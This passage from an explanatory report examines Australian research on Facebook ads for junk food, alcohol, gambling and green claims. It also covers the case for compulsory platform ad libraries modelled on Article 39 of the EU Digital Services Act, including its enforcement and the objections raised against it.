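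Australia has moved much more slowly. The Australian Department of Health and Aged Care promised on its *Public Consultation* page that the government would receive recommendations by mid-2024, but the feasibility study is dated November 2025, and the department published it in May 2026. The study concludes that the industry's own codes don't protect children well enough and that legislation would probably do better. It rates a complete ban on online marketing of unhealthy food as very likely to meet the government's aims but only moderately feasible, partly because individually targeted ads are hard to monitor.

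The study also notes a practical problem with the broad ban, which is that no country has yet made a legal definition of an "unhealthy food brand" work. Northcott and colleagues treated a brand as unhealthy if it was a top seller in one of the categories in the government's guide. That definition is reasonable for research and easy to apply to KFC, but it is harder to apply to a company that sells both soft drink and bottled water, and a law would have to classify each such company.

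The Assistant Health Minister responded that the government would take time to consider its next steps, according to *Government feasibility study flags stronger options to curb unhealthy food marketing*, from the food manufacturers' association (AFGC). Public health leaders called for an urgent response and national legislation in Dietitians Australia's *Joint statement government must act now*. When the study came out, Australia had no national law specifically restricting unhealthy food marketing. South Australia has banned unhealthy food ads on state-owned buses, trains and trams since July 2025, but the ban does not cover ads in Facebook feeds such as Jimmy's.

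### Alcohol, and people trying to drink less

Carah and Hayden's alcohol research covers the same year as the food study. Angus and colleagues report that it found 2,624 unique ads from a list of 263 producers and retailers, and that volunteers saw these ads 7,568 times. That is more than the food study found, but the alcohol list was over three times as long, so the totals don't reliably show which industry advertises more.

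The alcohol researchers are mainly concerned with how the delivery system chooses who sees an ad. It selects the people most likely to click and buy, and past behaviour is a good guide to that. The system may therefore rate someone who used to buy a lot of wine online as a very likely buyer, even if they stopped last month.

To study this, researchers needed volunteers whose history with alcohol or gambling they knew. *How Alcohol and Gambling Companies Target People Most at Risk* (Hayden, Newton and colleagues, 2024), which Parker did not co-author, reports on a small pilot with such people. Eleven took part, according to the University of Queensland's *Facebook ads targeting people at risk of harm under scrutiny* (2024), though the published findings cover ten. An Android app collected ads from their phones for a week. Participants also gave the researchers Facebook's lists of their supposed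 interests and of the companies that had uploaded data about them, and discussed the ads in interviews.

Facebook had tagged the ten people with 89 interests related to alcohol or gambling. In total, 201 alcohol companies and 63 gambling companies had uploaded data about them. One woman who was trying to drink less was on the lists of 123 alcohol companies, and one in four of the ads the app copied from her feed promoted alcohol. Almost two-thirds of the ads collected from a man who was trying to bet less were for gambling, and he often saw 15 or more gambling ads in a row.

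Unlike the food study, the uploads give evidence of a step the advertiser itself took, since a company has to decide to give Facebook a customer's details. But an upload doesn't prove that the company aimed ads at that customer, because advertisers can also use targeting tools to exclude people, as the AANA notes. A responsible betting company might upload a list of problem gamblers so that Facebook doesn't show them its ads. If such lists were used, they evidently did little to protect the man who was shown 15 gambling ads in a row.

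The pilot also can't show whether the system singles out vulnerable people or finds keen customers, some of whom are vulnerable. Testing this would require a comparison with people who drink or bet as much but aren't in trouble. The Foundation for Alcohol Research and Education, which campaigns for tighter rules, published the report and funded it jointly with the health promotion agency VicHealth. In the ADM+S Centre's *Research reveals Facebook, alcohol and gambling companies target ads at Australians* (2024), the foundation's chief executive says the companies "deliberately prey" on the people most susceptible to harm. Data from ten people can't show intent, though the effect on someone trying to stop may be much the same without it.

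Alcohol-related interest tags don't seem to be rare among younger users. Nickels (2023), in *Research informs government debate on targeted advertising of harmful products*, describes a separate study in which Facebook and Instagram had assigned interests such as "beer" or "bars" to 42 per cent of participants aged 16 to 25. Some of them were under 18, the legal drinking age in Australia. These tags make it possible to target users with alcohol ads, but they don't show that the participants received any.

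One participant in the pilot, Oliver, complained that he could not opt out of alcohol ads. The national opt-out register in the 2026 gambling law will cover betting but not alcohol.

### Green claims

Parker also worked on *Seeing Green* (2023), a report on environmental claims in Facebook ads, with Bagnara, Obeid and Chandni Gupta of the Consumer Policy Research Centre. According to Angus and colleagues, the team took 27 search terms from regulators' warnings and from a survey that asked 2,000 Australians which green words they had seen in advertising. The search returned 19,707 unique ads from 5,430 advertisers. This was too many to check by hand, so the team checked only the most visible advertisers, who accounted for about 70 per cent of the observations, and removed ads that had nothing to do with the environment. That left 8,963 ads from 482 advertisers.

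The team kept any ad that referred to an environmental idea, including ads from government agencies and campaign groups. Ads from WWF Australia would qualify, for example. The total of 8,963 is therefore not a count of greenwashing, which means making a product or company look better for the environment than it is.

Even a vague claim from an ordinary company isn't necessarily unlawful. The ACCC reviewed businesses' online claims and found that 57 per cent of the businesses made "concerning" ones, which were vague, meaningless or hard to substantiate. Angus and colleagues say such claims warrant investigation because they *may* be misleading. To show that a claim is misleading, an investigator has to work out what an ordinary customer would take it to mean and then check whether that is true. Checking usually requires facts about farms, factories or recycling plants that the ad doesn't contain.

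One of the ads in Noah's 42 seconds promoted Pepsi in bottles made from recycled plastic, with the slogan "Max Taste Towards No Waste". An investigator could check whether the plastic was recycled, but it is much harder to say what evidence would prove the slogan false, because a company can be moving "towards" no waste while producing a great deal of it.

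## What platforms should have to show the public

Laws on casino ads, junk food and green claims all depend on somebody noticing when a company breaks them. Parker and the Observatory's other researchers argue that the same is true of any ban on harmful ads. Breaches are hard to find when only the people who receive an ad can see it, and the tools that platforms offer voluntarily don't fill the gap. The researchers therefore argue that platforms should have to open their advertising to regulators and researchers, and that governments should fund independent monitoring.

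In their gambling paper, Parker and colleagues called for compulsory ad libraries and for platforms to explain how they apply their own ad policies and how their algorithms choose an audience. The centre called for public funding in a submission that Angus presented to a Senate inquiry in 2025.

KFC would probably obey a ban on burger ads even if nobody were checking Facebook, because it has a reputation to protect and restaurants in Australia. Bans on ads from offshore casinos and scammers probably depend much more on someone being able to find the breaches. A platform could try to catch those ads itself, but its own checks can fail badly. In *Why we need better oversight of targeted online advertising*, Andrejevic, Angus and Burgess describe a test in which the campaign group Reset Australia submitted fake political ads to Facebook. Facebook approved them, including one that said the coming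 federal election had been cancelled because of Covid-19. Reset withdrew the ads before they ran.

### What the platforms already offer

In 2022 a team led by Kiah Hawker of the University of Queensland audited the voluntary tools of seven platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, for the Foundation for Alcohol Research and Education (FARE). Carah and Angus co-wrote the report, *Advertisements on digital platforms*, but Parker did not. Among other things, the team asked whether an outsider could see deleted ads, download ads for analysis, or find out what an ad cost, whom it targeted and how many people it reached.

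According to FARE, every platform failed, and TikTok had no transparency tools. Only Facebook and Instagram listed all their current ads. Most of those ads disappeared from the list when their campaigns ended, as the team explains in *Australian researchers have just audited dark advertising* (AdNews, 2022).

A staff member of FARE, a campaign group, worked on the audit, but anyone could have checked the results with the same tools. The audit's age is a bigger problem, because TikTok has since built an ad library in Europe. It did so under a law that requires one, which tends to support the researchers' case.

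Facebook's WAIST notes explain an ad only to the person who receives it. They usually give an age range, gender and location, which together describe a huge audience. "Women aged 25 to 54 in Queensland", for example, would cover about a million people and couldn't explain why one of them saw an ad and her neighbour didn't. Interest tags are more specific but hard to interpret, because the project found nearly as many different tags as distinct ads.

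Angus and colleagues drew the tags as a network. They linked two tags if Facebook gave both as reasons for the same ad, and made the link stronger the more often this happened. The tags clustered around themes such as music, sport, and food and drink. A map like this could help show whether combinations of harmless-looking interests stand in for race, sexuality or class, though the team presents this only as something to investigate. Nobody could draw the map from just the reasons Facebook gives them for the ads they see, and Facebook doesn't publish how often it uses each tag.

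### Why the ads alone are not enough

Public copies of every ad a platform had run would not reveal who had been shown each one. A job ad might look unobjectionable, but the platform could have broken anti-discrimination law by showing it only to men. According to Andrejevic and colleagues, Facebook paid more than $6 million in 2019 to settle an American lawsuit about this kind of discrimination.

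The order of ads matters too. One man in the alcohol and gambling pilot saw 15 gambling ads in a row. An archive would list these as separate ads, each of which might be legal and ordinary. To see a problem, an investigator needs to know that the same person saw them all, one after another.

### What Article 39 requires

Parker and colleagues want Australia to follow Article 39 of the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union to keep a public ad library. Australia would need a lower threshold, since its population is well below 45 million.

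The library must be searchable, and must hold each ad while it runs and for a year afterwards. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 39 DSA*, it must show:

- the ad's content, the advertiser, and whoever paid if that was someone else
- when the ad ran and how many people it reached
- whether it was meant for particular groups, and the main criteria used to include or exclude people
- where it was aimed at such groups, how many of their members it reached in each EU country

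Parker and colleagues describe what Article 39 requires as "full information about targeting", which overstates it. The rule covers the groups an ad was meant for. If an advertiser asks for all adults but the algorithm favours young men, an ad library could meet the minimum without showing this. An Australian law based on Parker's broader definition of targeting would have to go further. Article 39 also doesn't require platforms to disclose what an ad cost.

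Another gap is that when a platform removes an ad because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, the library must leave out the ad's content and the names of the advertiser and payer. It must give information about the removal instead. This stops the library from republishing illegal ads. But if Facebook had removed the BitStarz ads under such a rule, ACMA could no longer have used the library to check the name against its blocklist. An Australian version could keep these details available to regulators and approved researchers.

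### What enforcement has shown

TikTok had an ad library, but in May 2025 the European Commission, which enforces Article 39, reached the preliminary view that people could not search it comprehensively, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission preliminarily findings*. That December, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* sets these out. TikTok agreed to show ads in full, including their links, and to add information within 24 hours. It had up to a year to make some of the changes.

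TikTok also agreed to publish total figures for the gender, age group and country of the people its ads reach. The same figures for Facebook in Australia would largely settle whether fast-food ads go disproportionately to young men, which Northcott and colleagues had to study using a few hundred volunteers. The figures still wouldn't show whether the advertiser or the algorithm was responsible for any imbalance, or the sequence of ads any one person saw.

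X, formerly Twitter, was less cooperative. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned its ad library. EU Reporter's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* explains that the library was very slow and lacked basic information, including what ads said and which company had paid for them. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the library and gave it six months to do so, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in how X would audit the changes. Even if X meets the deadline, it will have taken about three years to fix the library after the Commission opened its case in December 2023.

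The Commission has since started work on guidelines for how ad libraries should function. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026) reports that the Commission asked for evidence in November 2026, four years after the DSA became law. Australia could avoid some of this trouble by writing search functions, deadlines and a standard format into its rules from the start.

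There is also little sign that libraries reduce harm by themselves. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concludes that the DSA has not yet made it clearer how well large platforms prevent harm from their ad systems. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found Meta, which is also subject to Article 39, in breach of the DSA. Millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had produced billions of views in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The finding concerns Meta's separate duty to assess and reduce risks. One suggested remedy is to verify who the advertisers are, much as Parker and colleagues wanted Meta to do after BitStarz.

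### Privacy, business secrets and cost

Facebook has cited privacy as a reason to act against outside monitoring. In August 2021 it disabled the accounts of researchers who ran New York University's ad observatory, one of the models for the Australian project. Facebook said that the observatory's browser plugin collected data about people who hadn't agreed to it. Those people turned out to be advertisers, whose names already appear on their ads. The researchers replied that the plugin copied ads and took no private information about users.

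The objection is weaker still against a compulsory library, because Article 39 bars platforms from including personal data about the people who see the ads. But it has some force for advertisers who are private individuals. Prescott (2026), in *Advertising Transparency Under the EU Digital Services Act*, reports that the companies behind Pornhub and XVideos argued that a public library would expose their advertisers to harassment by anti-pornography groups. Some of these advertisers could be individual performers promoting their own channels.

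The EU's Court of Justice refused to suspend the duty for either company, but it didn't really answer this argument. Pornhub's owner had raised it too late. In the XVideos case, the court called the risk speculative and said that at that stage it could consider only harm to the company itself. An Australian law could avoid the problem by showing the names of companies to the public, but the names of individuals only to regulators and approved researchers.

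Amazon objected that an ad library would reveal its advertisers' best strategies to competitors and drive them to smaller sites. The court was not persuaded, because advertising brought in only 7 per cent of Amazon's revenue and the company's expert had offered hypotheses without showing that they were likely. XVideos earned all its revenue from advertising but also lost, because it hadn't shown that it would have to close. The court added that advertisers moving to smaller sites would not defeat the purpose of the law, since the largest platforms pose particular risks. Both decisions concerned temporary relief. The EU's General Court later dismissed Amazon's main challenge to its designation as a very large platform, in *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025).

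Platforms already hold most of the information a library needs, so their extra costs are mainly for storage and a decent search tool. Even if platforms have to publish their ads, governments may still have reason to pay researchers to collect them, because somebody has to check the library. If volunteers donate an ad that the library omits or attributes to the wrong company, researchers have caught an error that nobody could find by searching the library alone.

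### Phones and the 2025 election

The Observatory's second phase combines both sources. In a January 2025 talk, *Improving the Observability of Platform-Based Advertising*, Parker described three ways of gathering ads: downloading them from platforms' libraries, the browser plugin, and a "privacy-aware" app that captures what appears on a phone's screen. The app is part of ADM+S's Mobile Ad Observatory Toolkit. Privacy is harder to protect with the app than with the plugin, because friends' posts and private messages appear on the same screen as the ads.

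During the 2025 federal election, the team collected ads through a mobile app. More than 100 volunteers donated over 22,000 ads from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in four weeks, including hundreds of political ads (ADM+S, 2025). That is roughly 220 ads each, compared with an average of about 560 per donor over the desktop plugin's entire first year. The comparison is rough because many of the earlier volunteers joined partway through that year, but it suggests that a desktop plugin misses many ads.

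Angus told the Senate inquiry that some of the political ads came from lobby groups posing as grassroots organisations, a practice known as astroturfing. Examples given to the inquiry included Australians for Natural Gas and Mums for Nuclear, which appeared suddenly around the campaign and spent tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars on ads. A volunteer's phone can't record what an advertiser spent, so those figures presumably came from the platforms' ad libraries, which contain more information about political ads than about others. A hundred volunteers can find such groups but are far too few to estimate how many voters saw their ads.

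Article 39 would only partly help here, because it would make a platform name whoever paid for an ad, but that name might be "Mums for Nuclear". ADM+S therefore asked for real-time disclosure of third-party funding, and for access to platform data that extends the European model. The EU has separate rules for political ads, and its new library of these ads will record where the money comes from. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that a voluntary pilot opened in October 2026.

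### Ads made for one viewer

Ad libraries are designed for fixed ads that platforms show to many people. Parker and colleagues warned in 2023 that ad systems were producing more variants of each ad and matching them to individuals in ways that even the platforms might struggle to explain. In *Online ads are becoming harder to spot*, Carah, Angus and Hayden (2026) report that by June 2026 Google, Meta and TikTok's owner ByteDance were all expanding tools that use AI to generate ads. They imagine someone telling an AI assistant about feeling stressed and being offered a discount on a case of wine, in an ad that perhaps nobody else would ever see.

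Carah and colleagues want archives to include these AI variations. This seems technically possible, because a platform has to produce each version before showing it. But an archive with millions of nearly identical wine ads would be hard to use. Keeping the advertiser's instructions and materials with a large sample of the resulting ads might be more practical, although the sample could miss a version that breaks the law.

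Generated ads also strengthen the privacy objection. An ad written in response to a private conversation may reveal something about the person who had it, even if it doesn't name them. Article 39 requires platforms to publish an ad's content without personal data about its viewers, which may be impossible for an ad like this.

ChatGPT could be an early test. The Commission designated it a very large search engine in August 2026, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million users in the EU. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with duties that include ad transparency. Article 39 will apply to any ads ChatGPT shows to people in the EU.

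Researchers who collect ads themselves face the more basic difficulty of recognising them. The Observatory's original plugin relied on "Sponsored" labels, which Facebook and Instagram recently replaced with smaller ones that say "Ad". Carah and colleagues propose clear labels that both people and software can read. They also want platforms to give accurate information about targeting and delivery, and to say when and how they used AI in an ad.

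### Where Australian law stands

As of late 2026, Australia appears to have no general equivalent of Article 39. The gambling law passed in August lets ACMA demand information from online services, but it doesn't give the public access to their advertising or cover other products.

A broader rule would most likely come through the digital duty of care that the government has been developing, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. In June 2026 Carah and colleagues still described it as "emerging", and said that discussion had focused on misinformation, scams, abuse and risks to children. They want it to include disclosure duties for advertising. The DSA has separate duties to manage risks and to keep an ad library. If Australia adopts only a duty to manage risks, regulators will have to judge a platform's ads largely from what the platform tells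 them and what volunteers happen to record.
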